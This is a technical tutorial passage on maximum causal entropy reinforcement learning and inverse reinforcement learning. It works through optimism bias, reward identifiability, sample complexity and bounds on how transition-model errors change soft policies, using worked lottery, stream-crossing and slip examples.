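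Suppose 1,000 agents face the lottery, and half of them enter while the rest take the sure payoff. After subtracting 3 from every payoff, a win always earns the label, the sure payoff earns it with probability e⁻² = 0.135, and a loss earns it with probability e⁻⁶ = 0.0025. On average, the label goes to all 250 winners, about 68 of the 500 agents who took the sure payoff, and fewer than one loser. So 79% of the labelled agents entered the lottery, and 99.75% of those won. The inference correctly describes the labelled group, but it is poor advice for a new agent, who would still have only a 50% chance of winning after entering.

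Conditioning on success changes the dynamics as well as the policy. The transition probabilities within the labelled group are

T*(s′ | s, a) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′)/α)

where V is the optimistic value from the recursion above. Levine interprets this as an agent that may alter the dynamics but pays a penalty for departing from the true ones. Such an agent would sensibly spend its influence on removing rare disasters. *Entropy Regularized Reinforcement Learning Using Large Deviation Theory* (2021) solves for these altered dynamics along with the policy, which makes sense if the agent really has that influence. A gambler with a fair coin does not.

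By altering the dynamics, the method introduces a model error of its own. In the lottery, the supplied model gives a win a probability of 0.5 and the altered model gives it 0.9975, so the transition error between them is d = 0.995, about half the maximum. Unlike estimation errors, which can go in either direction and tend to shrink with more data, this error always favours good outcomes and remains even when the supplied transition model is perfect.

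Levine solves this by holding the dynamics fixed and letting only the policy change. A plain average then replaces the logarithm of averaged exponentials, which restores the causal recursion. The causal policy comes as close as possible to the distribution of the labelled trajectories without altering the environment, where closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one distribution is from another.

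Temperature affects the two distortions in opposite ways. The table gives the probability of entering the lottery under each method, and the last column gives the chance of winning under the altered dynamics.

| Temperature α | Causal policy | Transition entropy added | Trajectories weighted by reward | Implied chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
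| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.9975 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The bonus for noise is proportional to α, so it matters most at high temperatures, whereas optimism about luck fades as α rises. When outcomes differ by little compared with α, this optimism adds roughly the variance of the next state's value divided by 2α. At low temperatures, trajectory weighting approaches the policy that would be best if every gamble paid off, rather than the ordinary optimal policy. Lowering the temperature to make the policy less random and more rewarding would therefore make it reckless.

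### Where outcomes are nearly certain

If the dynamics are deterministic, each action in a given state has only one possible next state. Transition entropy is then zero, there are no chance outcomes to anticipate, and averaging over next states changes nothing, so all the methods give the same policy. Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal policy's trajectory probabilities reduce to the 2008 formula in this case, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also treats the two models as identical when the dynamics are deterministic.

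Ziebart and colleagues built the 2008 model for a problem of this kind, predicting taxi drivers' routes. They recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles, and represented the road network as a deterministic environment with over 300,000 road segments. On test trips, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for turn-by-turn choice and 72.4% for the fastest route.

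Determinism is a reasonable assumption for this task, since a driver who turns left ends up on the street to the left. Traffic makes the duration of a trip random, but the researchers put the expected duration into the cost of each road segment rather than into the transitions. The experiment therefore supports weighting whole paths, but it did not test the approximation for random outcomes, because the road network was modeled as deterministic.

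The approximation can also work when outcomes are only slightly random. In the stream example at α = 1, the robot takes the stone with probability 0.613 under the approximation and 0.603 under the causal policy. The altered dynamics give a 1% chance of slipping instead of 5%, but a fall is so mild that the choice barely changes. If the robot fell off a cliff instead, with a value of −100, the probability of taking the stone would still be 0.61 under the 2008 model, but 0.01 under the causal policy. An environment therefore counts as nearly deterministic for this purpose only if its unlikely outcomes are also fairly mild.

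*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) compared the causal method with the 2008 method on a task called RiskyPath. An agent can reach a goal safely in two steps or try a shortcut, which leads with equal probability to the goal or to a trap. Each step at the goal gives a reward of 1, and each step in the trap gives −100. Arriving one step sooner adds 1 to the total reward, while the 2008 model subtracts only 0.69 for relying on a 50% chance, so it favours the shortcut. The researchers gave both methods demonstrations from an optimal policy and ran each with 15 random seeds. The causal method learned to perform well and the 2008 method performed poorly. The researchers designed the task to expose this flaw, so the result confirms the mechanism but does not show how often it causes problems in practice.

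The deterministic assumption remains common. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers methods for inferring the constraints a demonstrator obeys, finds it in the algorithms based on ordinary maximum entropy and uses causal entropy for stochastic environments. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still gives the product of exponentiated reward and transition probabilities as the formula for stochastic environments. A reader who uses this formula in such an environment needs to check how bad the unlikely outcomes are, because they have little effect on its result.

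## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

The soft recursion turns a reward into a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. It suits tasks such as driving, which people can do easily but would struggle to score with a formula.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Requiring only that the observed behaviour be optimal for the inferred reward does little to identify that reward. If every reward is zero, all policies earn the same and all are optimal, so zero explains any behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Gleave and Toyer point to a more harmful ambiguity, in which two rewards can agree wherever the demonstrator went and disagree elsewhere. For example, watching a walker who always takes the bridge doesn't show us what they would do after a fall.

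Feature matching, which Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used in 2004, requires a policy's expected feature totals to equal the demonstrator's. The policy and the demonstrator then earn the same expected reward for any weighting of the features, even if the demonstrator is not optimal. The maximum causal entropy problem uses feature matching as its constraint.

Suppose a walker crosses two streams a day, each by a stone or a bridge, and uses a stone once a day on average. The reward's only feature is the number of stone crossings. If its weight is positive, the optimal policy uses two stones a day, and if the weight is negative it uses none, so neither matches the observed average. Ziebart and colleagues say that usually no truly optimal policy has the observed totals, but many stochastic ones do. The walker could always use the stone at the first stream and the bridge at the second, which gives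 a causal entropy of 0 bits. They could toss a coin each morning and cross both streams the same way, which gives 1 bit, or toss a separate coin at each stream, which gives 2 bits. All three policies average one stone a day, and the maximum causal entropy principle selects the last. Alkır and colleagues call this the least biased explanation of the data.

The principle also prevents the zero reward from fitting every demonstrator. The maximum causal entropy policy for a zero reward is the most random one available, so that reward now fits only a demonstrator who behaves that way.

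### The learning loop

The learner still has to find the weights. Take a single stream with a stone that has a slip probability of 0.05 and a bridge that is always dry. Over many crossings, the walker ends up in the water 1% of the time. The only feature is whether the walker falls in, θ is its weight, and the temperature is 1. Starting from θ = 0, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Backward pass: compute the soft values from the last step to the first, using the current weights and the transition model, and read off the policy. With θ = 0, falling in costs nothing, so the policy takes the stone with probability 0.5.
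2. Forward pass: start from the initial state, use the policy and the transition model to compute how often the walker reaches each state, and add up the expected features. Here that gives 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 falls per crossing.
3. Gradient: subtract the expected features from the observed ones, which gives 0.01 − 0.025 = −0.015.
4. Update: move the weights a short way in the direction of the gradient and return to the first step.

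With a step size of 500, θ goes to −7.5, then to −12.7, and settles at −27.7. At that weight the stone is worth 0.05 × (−27.7) = −1.39 compared with the bridge, so the policy takes the stone with probability 0.2 and falls in 1% of the time, as observed. Because the problem is convex, standard gradient methods reach the best-fitting weights. Each round requires solving a complete planning problem, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

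The calculation used the model's slip probability twice, in the backward pass to set the value of the stone at 0.05θ and in the forward pass to convert stone crossings into falls. But the observed 1% came from the real stream. The observed totals also have to be achievable in the model. Here no policy falls in more than 5% of the time, so if a walker from a more slippery stream fell in 6% of the time, the fitting procedure would increase θ without limit.

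### The same weights by maximum likelihood

Statisticians often fit a model by choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Applied to the softmax policy, this method leads to the same gradient. The log-probability of a demonstration, given its starting state, is

log P = Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₜ log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The second sum does not contain the weights, so it has no effect on which weights fit best. The first sum is minus the forecaster's total penalty, so the same cancellation of soft values gives, for γ = 1,

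expected Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = (expected total reward of the demonstrator − V(s₁))/α

As a weight θᵢ increases, the demonstrator's total reward rises at a rate equal to the observed total of feature i. The soft value V(s₁) rises at a rate equal to the expected total of feature i under the policy, because the derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average over actions weighted by their softmax probabilities. Applying this average at every step gives the expected total. The gradient is therefore the observed total minus the expected total, divided by α.

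Gleave and Toyer note that this derivation has the advantage of still working if a neural network replaces the weighted sum of features. The derivatives of the network's output then replace the feature totals. The maximum entropy justification no longer applies in that case, but they report that the method seems to work well in practice.

The cancellation holds only on average, and the outcomes in a finite set of demonstrations depend partly on luck. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that feature matching and maximum likelihood agree given unlimited data, but that with finite data the equivalence is only guaranteed if the dynamics are deterministic. Suppose we watch 100 crossings and 20 of them use the stone. Maximum likelihood uses the choices, so it gives θ = −27.7 however many falls there are. Feature matching uses the number of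 falls. One fall also gives −27.7, but matching three falls would require a policy that takes the stone 60% of the time, and θ would be +8.1, as if the walker liked falling in. Three or more falls happen in about 8% of such samples. In 36% there are no falls, and θ then diverges to minus infinity.

Ziebart and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights to allow for small samples. Maximum likelihood is an alternative, but with random dynamics its objective is generally not convex, so a gradient method can get stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for random dynamics can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

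### What perfect data would reveal

Suppose the learner knows the demonstrator's exact policy, the true dynamics, the discount factor and the temperature. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards then produce the same maximum causal entropy policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, outcome redistribution, or both.

Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward to

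R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the robot receives +1 for every step it spends on the far bank, with γ = 0.9, and we give the far bank a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of 0. The potential adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for crossing and 9 − 10 = −1 to the reward for each later step on the far bank, which cancels the original +1. The new reward is therefore a single payment of 9 for arriving. Both rewards are worth 9 to a robot that gets across, so an observer cannot tell from its behaviour whether it values being on the far bank or only getting there.

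Outcome redistribution, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, changes the reward of individual outcomes but keeps the expected reward of each action the same:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′), where the sums run over next states s′

Suppose one walker gets no reward from the crossing itself, whether it ends wet or dry, and another gets +1 for staying dry and −19 for slipping. With a slip probability of 0.05, the second walker's expected reward is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0, the same as the first's, so the two behave identically. An outcome with probability zero can have any reward without affecting behaviour, so on a stone where nobody ever slips, no amount of data would show how much the walker dislikes falling.

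Neither change affects the ranking of policies under the same dynamics and discount factor. Skalse and Abate therefore regard the ambiguity as unproblematic, provided that the demonstrator follows a maximum causal entropy policy and the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was learned. The second condition matters for the two walkers above because, if the slip probability rose to 0.1, the stone would still be worth 0 to the first walker but −1 to the second.

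The temperature also has to be known, because behaviour alone determines only the ratio of reward to temperature.

One reward that fits the data can be computed without a transition model. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy, log π(a | s), as the reward. At a temperature of 1, the soft value of every state is then log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0. The expected future value is therefore zero whatever the transitions are, and the policy for this reward is the softmax of log π, which is π itself. For the walker who takes the stone 20% of the time, the reward is log 0.2 = −1.61 for the stone and log 0.8 = −0.22 for the bridge. The difference is 1.39, the same as in the learning loop.

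This reward is enough to compare policies under the demonstrator's own dynamics and discount factor, but summing it along a policy's path still requires a transition model. It combines an action's immediate appeal with everything the action leads to. The −1.39 could mean that the walker dislikes falling in, or that they find the stone itself unpleasant and don't mind the water. Telling these explanations apart requires a transition model and a further assumption about the reward, such as the learning loop's assumption that only falls matter.

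### An early test with a noisy pilot

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on a simulated helicopter with linear dynamics and random disturbances. They took an optimal controller for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. They used two methods to infer the cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, from these flights. They then computed the best controller for each inferred cost and measured its performance under the true cost.

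The rival method was maximum margin planning, which looks for a cost function that gives the demonstrations a clearly lower cost than the alternatives. Its controller performed poorly because no cost function makes noisy flights of this kind optimal. The controller based on maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the noisy pilot.

The second result follows from the mathematics of this special case. The features are squares and products of the state and action variables, and the true cost is a weighted sum of them, so matching their totals also matches the pilot's expected cost. The maximum causal entropy policy is again the optimal controller plus random noise, but the controller is now optimal for the inferred cost. Removing the noise leaves the average path unchanged and reduces the scatter around it. Scatter can only add to a quadratic cost. The experiment used known dynamics, so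 it does not show what happens when the learner misjudges how the helicopter responds.

The method can therefore match the performance of suboptimal demonstrators without assuming that they are optimal. It treats their mistakes as random and, as Gleave and Toyer stress, gives every possible demonstration some probability. But it also assumes that serious mistakes are rare. At a temperature of 1, an action whose soft value is 5 below that of the best action should occur less than 1% as often. If a demonstrator regularly makes such a mistake, the learner will infer that they like the result.

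Pooling several imperfect demonstrators does not necessarily help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a pooling method that assumes one shared reward and fixes each demonstrator's temperature in advance, based on their stated suboptimality. The paper constructs a finite dataset for which every solution of this method has a constant suboptimality gap.

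### How much data the learner needs

Recent work shows how quickly the inferred reward improves with more data, though the strongest results assume that the learner knows the true dynamics. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's, minus the divergence that would remain under the best available reward, shrinks at the same rate. Earlier bounds shrank only as 1/√n, so making them ten times smaller required a hundred times as many demonstrations, rather than ten times as many. If the dynamics are deterministic and some reward of this form explains the demonstrator, no method can improve on the new rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors. With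 random dynamics, the number of demonstrations needed before the bound applies can grow with the square of the planning horizon.

A reward can also be inferred using a simulator instead of known transition probabilities. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, 2024) assumes a simulator that can generate a next state for any state and action. Its algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε² simulated samples to find a reward for which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal, and on the order of 1/ε⁴ to find a policy within ε of the demonstrator's. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 10,000 times as many samples for the policy.

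Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the demonstrator's policy from one long record of N steps, then choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square. If the dynamics are known and the policy belongs to a family with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error in the reward falls roughly as 1/N, and the bound contains no factor for the effective horizon. If the policy is known only to vary smoothly with the state, the error falls much more slowly. With ten state variables and soft action values that are smooth to second order, halving the squared error takes about 11 times as much data.

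When the learner has to approximate the dynamics, the error bounds again depend on the horizon. In the bound of Belomestny and colleagues, an error in the approximate transition model is multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also learns about the transitions from data, and its bound on the reward error grows in proportion to the effective horizon. It fits the policy with a classifier, estimates long-run consequences by regression, and selects one reward by fixing its average in each state, for example by giving a "do nothing" action a reward of zero.

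That bound also gets worse if the demonstrator rarely takes some actions. One source of error grows as 1/√p, where p is the probability of the least likely action, so a demonstrator who is almost perfectly consistent is hard to learn from. In simulations with 40 actions, the method had a mean squared error below 0.5, compared with more than 4 for an earlier method that depended on observations of a single reference action. The simulated transitions were deterministic, so the comparison did not test how well the method works when outcomes are random.

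*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) presents a method that is guaranteed to converge to the best solution without estimating transition probabilities. The method matched or outperformed existing ones on John Rust's problem of when to replace a bus engine, including a version with a very large number of states.

A confidence interval is often more useful than a convergence rate. Van der Laan and colleagues provide one for quantities such as the value of a new policy, using transitions estimated from the same kind of data. They add a correction to the estimate so that errors in the estimated policy and transitions affect it only through their squares and products, which shrink faster than the errors themselves. The intervals require a known discount factor and a demonstrator who chooses by the softmax rule.

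Several of these guarantees allow for misspecification, but the word has different meanings. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use it to mean that no reward in the chosen class reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour. In that case, the learner converges to the closest fit. Belomestny and colleagues allow for a family of policies that does not contain the demonstrator's, which leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

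The demonstrator may also not follow the softmax rule, and we cannot detect this from the data. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is a maximum causal entropy policy when the reward is the logarithm of its action probabilities. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* acknowledges that the recovered reward is still well defined but need not be the one the agent cares about. None of these three meanings covers a learner whose transition model stays wrong however much data it collects.

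## How an error in the transition model changes the policy

Suppose a planner computes the maximum causal entropy policy from a transition model T′ when the true dynamics are T. The reward, temperature and planning horizon stay the same, so any difference between this policy and the one computed from T comes from the model. In the soft recursion, an error in T′ changes the average of V(s′) over next states, which changes the soft value of the current state through the log-sum-exp. The average one step earlier includes this incorrect value, and the model adds another error there.

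### The error from one step

Take a state and action for which the two models' predictions are an ℓ1 distance d apart. Turning one prediction into the other means moving a probability of d/2 from some next states to others. The average changes most if all of it moves from the state with the lowest soft value to the state with the highest, so

|Σ T′(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)| ≤ (d/2) × (largest V − smallest V)

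The difference in the last bracket is the spread of the soft values. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) proves this inequality to bound how far an agent's policy shifts when its transition probabilities change with the large population around it. The lemmas apply equally well when the change in transition probabilities is a modelling error.

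If every soft action value in a state is wrong by at most x, the log-sum-exp gives a soft value for the state that is also wrong by at most x. This is because raising every action value by x raises the soft value by exactly x, and raising some of them by less cannot raise it further. Akbaş and colleagues point out that this holds at any temperature α. The temperature matters only when the values are converted into action probabilities.

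### Adding up over the horizon

The damage one step can do depends on the spread, which grows with the number of steps remaining. Suppose every state has n actions, rewards lie between R_min and R_max, and there is no discounting. Let ΔR = R_max − R_min. Counting weighted entropy, an agent that picks actions uniformly at random gets at least R_min + α log n per step, and no policy gets more than R_max + α log n. Soft values with h steps remaining therefore differ by at most hΔR.

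At the start of a plan of H steps, the average runs over states with H − 1 steps remaining, so the model adds an error of at most (d/2)(H − 1)ΔR. One step later it adds at most (d/2)(H − 2)ΔR, and at the last step there is no future to get wrong. The sum is

error in soft value ≤ (d/2)ΔR × [(H − 1) + (H − 2) + … + 1] = (d/4)H(H − 1)ΔR

Since log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α, and both Q and V can be off by this amount in opposite directions,

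change in log π(a | s) ≤ (d/2)H(H − 1)ΔR/α

Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples both limits, because errors can occur at twice as many steps and each can affect, on average, twice as much reward. Whatever the model, the error in a soft value can't exceed (H − 1)ΔR, because the immediate reward is known and everything after it lies within a range of that size. The quadratic limit exceeds this trivial limit when H is greater than 4/d, which is 40 steps for d = 0.1.

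The condition on the number of actions matters because, if states offer between n_min and n_max actions, the spread can grow by an extra α log(n_max/n_min) per step. Dividing by α then no longer makes the effect disappear at high temperatures. Suppose a planner has one choice left after going through a door, and believes the left door leads to a hall with eight exits and the right door to a closet with two. If rewards are small compared with α, the planner favours the left door by 4 to 1 however high the temperature. If the left door actually leads to another two-exit closet, the odds should have been even.

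### A slip the planner leaves out

An agent must commit to one of two options for H steps. The sure option gives a reward of 0.7 per step. The risky option gives a reward of 1 per step, but each reward is followed by a 5% chance of a slip, which permanently ends the rewards. The planner's model has no slips, so d = 0.1. The temperature is 1.

With H steps, the sure option is worth 0.7H. The risky option is worth H under the model, but its true value is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^(H−1).

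| Horizon H | Sure option | Risky option, assumed | Risky option, true | Limit on the error | Probability of risky, assumed model | Probability of risky, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 14 | 20 | 12.83 | 9.5 | 0.998 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 28 | 40 | 17.43 | 39 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

With a horizon of one step, leaving the slip out of the model makes no difference, because the reward comes before the slip. At five steps, the planner chooses the risky option somewhat too often. At 20 steps, it chooses that option almost every time, while a planner with the true model would choose it about one time in four. As the horizon grows, the planner becomes more likely to choose the risky option, even though the true model gives less reason to choose it.

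The actual error at five steps is 0.48, close to the limit of 0.5. At 20 steps it is 7.17, and the limit is 9.5. The derivation allows for a new slip at every step, but an agent that has already slipped cannot slip again, so the limit overstates the error by more as the horizon grows.

In the model, the risky option's advantage over the sure one is 0.3H, where H is the horizon. The error at first grows roughly as H², so it eventually overtakes the advantage. Here that happens at 16 steps, where the risky option is truly worth 11.197 and the sure one 11.2. A planner that looked only five steps ahead would not reach that point, which is the basic argument for deliberately shortening the horizon.

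### What the temperature changes

At 16 steps, where the two options are nearly tied, a small change in the slip probability reverses the choice of an ordinary optimal planner. At 0.049, the risky option is worth 11.27 and the planner always takes it. At 0.051, it is worth 11.12 and the planner never takes it. The two models are only 0.004 apart in ℓ1 distance. With a temperature of 1, the same change moves the soft policy's probability of taking the risky option from 0.52 to 0.48.

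Xu (2025) proves both parts of this contrast for changes in the reward in *The Policy Cliff*, a paper motivated by language models trained with reinforcement learning. When two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch the optimal policy from one to the other. Splitting the probability evenly among tied actions does not prevent this, since the slightest advantage for one action moves all the probability to it. The entropy-regularised policy has no such jumps. Xu shows that if two rewards differ by at most x everywhere, their entropy-regularised policies differ in any state by at most x/(α(1 − γ)) in ℓ1 distance.

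This result carries over to the dynamics, because planning with a wrong transition model is the same as planning with the right one and a wrong reward. One can rewrite the planner's recursion as if it used the true dynamics T together with the reward

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ [T′(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a)] V′(s′)

where V′ is the soft value that the planner computed. In the slip example, the planner acts like one that knows about the slips but expects each payment to come with a bonus of 5% of everything still to come. With 19 steps left after the current one, that makes 1.95 in place of 1. By the one-step inequality, the bonus is at most γ(d/2) times the spread of V′, so a small transition error is a small reward error, and the soft policy changes smoothly with it.

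*Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) lists two conditions that keep a policy from jumping as the environment changes. One is a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best. With such a gap, a small enough change leaves the optimal policy the same. The other is a softmax policy, which needs no gap. When one action is clearly best, a deterministic policy is therefore more stable under small changes than a softmax policy, which shifts slightly whenever the action values change.

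A temperature protects against value errors up to about its own size. At α = 0.01, raising the slip probability from 0.049 to 0.051 still moves the probability of the risky option from above 0.999 to below 0.001. The change is mathematically smooth, but too steep for the smoothness to be of practical use. In the 20-step problem, where the error is 7.17, a temperature of 10 brings the two probabilities to 0.65 and 0.47, compared with 0.998 and 0.24 at a temperature of 1. However, a higher temperature also makes the planner respond less to correct information.

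A longer horizon makes it harder to limit both the policy change and the reward lost to randomness, and when the horizon is long, no single temperature α does both. To keep the bound on the policy change fixed when the horizon doubles, α has to quadruple. The largest possible difference in value between two actions, HΔR, only doubles, so the policy approaches uniformly random choice over long horizons. But the bound on the reward lost to randomness is α log n per step, so keeping the total bound fixed requires a lower α as the horizon grows.

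Mai and Jaillet (2021), in *Robust Entropy-regularized Markov Decision Processes*, start from the premise that these stochastic policies are sensitive to the transition probabilities. This is consistent with the smoothness results because a smooth function can be very steep, as it is in the slip example at 20 steps.

### A bound for discounted problems

Viano and colleagues prove a limit on the policy change for endless discounted tasks, as a step towards their results on imitation. Let π and π′ be the maximum causal entropy policies for the same reward under two transition models, with a temperature of 1. Their Lemma 1 states that in every state

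‖π′ − π‖₁ ≤ 2 min{ κ√d/(1 − γ), κ²d/(1 − γ)² }

κ² = γ max{ R_max + log n, −R_min − log n }

The proof first bounds the error in the soft action values by d times the largest absolute soft value, times γ/(1 − γ). It then shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies is at most that error times their ℓ1 distance. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared ℓ1 distance is at most twice the divergence, so the distance is at most twice the error in the soft action values.

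An ℓ1 distance never exceeds 2, so the lemma gives a nontrivial bound only when the minimum is below 1. The second term in the minimum is the square of the first, so both fall below 1 at the same point, d = (1 − γ)²/κ². Below that point the term linear in d is always smaller, and the square-root term is smaller only above it, where the bound is trivial.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and two actions, κ² = 1.69γ. The transition error has to be below about 0.007 for γ = 0.9 and below about 0.00006 for γ = 0.99. An error in a slip probability counts twice in d, so the model's slip probability may be off by 0.0033 for γ = 0.9 and 0.00003 for γ = 0.99. Estimating a slip probability of around 0.05 with a standard error that small takes about 4,400 tries for γ = 0.9 and more than 50 million for γ = 0.99.

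These thresholds are stricter than they need to be, because the lemma depends on how far the soft values are from zero, when only their spread affects the policy. Adding a constant to every reward changes κ but not the policy. If we subtract 1.19 from every reward in this example, κ² falls from 1.69γ to 0.5γ, and the lemma becomes informative at d = 0.022 for γ = 0.9.

One can also use the spread from the start. With discounting, the spread of the soft values is at most ΔR/(1 − γ), and the errors added at each step sum to at most γdΔR/(2(1 − γ)²). Akbaş and colleagues prove that an error of x in the soft action values changes the softmax probabilities by at most x/α in ℓ1 distance, without going through Pinsker's inequality. Together these give

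‖π′ − π‖₁ ≤ γdΔR/(2α(1 − γ)²)

At α = 1 and ΔR = 1, this limit becomes informative at d = 0.044 for γ = 0.9 and d = 0.0004 for γ = 0.99. These thresholds are nearly seven times as large as those from the lemma as stated, but they still shrink with the square of the effective horizon.

We can check both limits against an endless version of the slip example with γ = 0.9. The sure option is worth 7, and the risky option is worth 10 under the model but only 6.90 under the true dynamics. The planner takes the risky option with probability 0.95 when the correct probability is 0.47, an ℓ1 distance of 0.96. This is a large change, but with d = 0.1 both limits are above 2, the largest possible ℓ1 distance, so neither is informative. At a slip probability of 0.0033, where the lemma's limit has just fallen below 2, the actual distance is 0.03. A planner whose model error is above these thresholds therefore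 has no guarantee, but its policy may well be close to the correct one.

### Predicting the value of a fixed policy

A related question is how well a model predicts the return of a policy that someone has already chosen. The standard answer is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in work on efficient exploration. For rewards between 0 and 1, it states that for every policy π and every starting state

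|value of π under T′ − value of π under T| ≤ γd/(2(1 − γ)²)

The proof follows the derivation above, with the policy's own average over actions replacing the log-sum-exp. If the model's rewards are also wrong by up to ε, the limit rises by ε/(1 − γ), which grows only in proportion to the effective horizon. A reward error adds the same amount at each step, but a transition error also affects every later step by putting the agent in the wrong state.

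For d = 0.1 the limit is 4.5 when γ = 0.9, out of a largest possible return of 10. When γ = 0.99 it is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the recursion, which lets the model misplace another d/2 of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. Tracking how much of the two predictions still overlaps gives a better limit:

|value of π under T′ − value of π under T| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d/2))

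This comes to 3.10 for γ = 0.9 and 83.2 for γ = 0.99. The bound cannot be improved, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In one model, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has probability d/2 per step of moving to a state with no reward. This is the risky option from the slip example, whose assumed and true values at γ = 0.9 are 10 and 6.90. For small d, the new formula reduces to the old one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from training models differently, since a finer analysis of the gap cannot improve the bound.

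The simulation lemma also bounds the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. The planner's policy scores at least as high in the model as any other policy, so its true shortfall cannot exceed the model's prediction error for that policy plus its prediction error for the truly best policy. Lobel and Parr give this argument for ordinary optimal policies, but it also holds when the objective includes weighted entropy, because a fixed policy has the same entropy in a given state under any transition model.

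The actual loss can be much smaller than the model's error in valuing an option. In the 20-step slip problem at α = 1, the model overvalues the risky option by 7.17. The faulty policy earns 12.83 on average and the correct one 13.72, so the planner loses 0.89. The true values of the two options differ by only 1.17, so a planner choosing between them cannot lose more than that, however badly it misjudges one of them.

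### Where errors do not build up

All these limits assume the worst case, in which the model is wrong everywhere, every error is in the same direction, and nothing ever brings the agent back on course. In several kinds of problem, model errors have a smaller effect.

An error does less harm if the agent meets it late. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, note that agents often start from the same few states, so most of their data comes from the early part of a task and the model is least reliable near the end. They adapt the simulation lemma to a discounted task of T steps and show that the limit is multiplied by γ^(T−L)(1 − γ^L)/(1 − γ^T) if the model is wrong only in states that the agent reaches in the last L steps. For T = 20, L = 5 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.23. Their formula values the future after any step as if the task never ended. The undiscounted derivation above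 counts only the reward that remains, so its limit falls further, from 9.5 to 0.5 for d = 0.1, a factor of 0.05.

Errors in states that the agent rarely visits also tend to matter less. A small error changes the soft value at the start in proportion to how often the policy passes through the affected state, and an error in a state that no sequence of actions can reach has no effect. A large error, however, can change which states the agent visits. If the policy takes some action one time in a thousand and the model overestimates that action's value by 7.17, as it does for the risky option, the probability rises to 0.57. The agent then often visits states that it would otherwise rarely visit, and for which it probably has little data.

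*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second simulation lemma that uses the model's error on data collected by some policy, rather than the largest error over all states and actions. The lemma adds a term for how far the policy being evaluated departs from the one that collected the data. This term is needed because the measured error leaves out unvisited states, and it is largest when planning produces behavior unlike that in the data.

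The error can also have little effect on the policy when one option is much better than the other. Suppose the sure option gives a reward of only 0.2 per step. Over 20 steps, the risky option is better by 16 under the faulty model and by 8.83 under the true one. The value error is 7.17 as before, but the probability of the risky option is above 0.999 in both cases, so the error is harmless if the agent only has to act. However, the log-probability of the sure option is −16 under the faulty model and −8.83 under the true one. An observer who uses the faulty model to fit a reward by maximum likelihood would treat a single choice of the sure option as overwhelming evidence against that reward, when it is only strong evidence.

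Fast mixing removes the dependence on the horizon altogether. Akbaş and colleagues assume that at every step, whatever the state and action, there is a probability of at least m that the next state comes from one common distribution. In effect, the world forgets what the agent did. Then the spread of the soft values stops growing with the horizon and stays below ΔR/m, and each step shrinks differences between old errors by a factor of 1 − m. If both transition models meet this condition, and all states offer the same actions, their argument gives

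‖π′ − π‖₁ ≤ dΔR/(2αm²)

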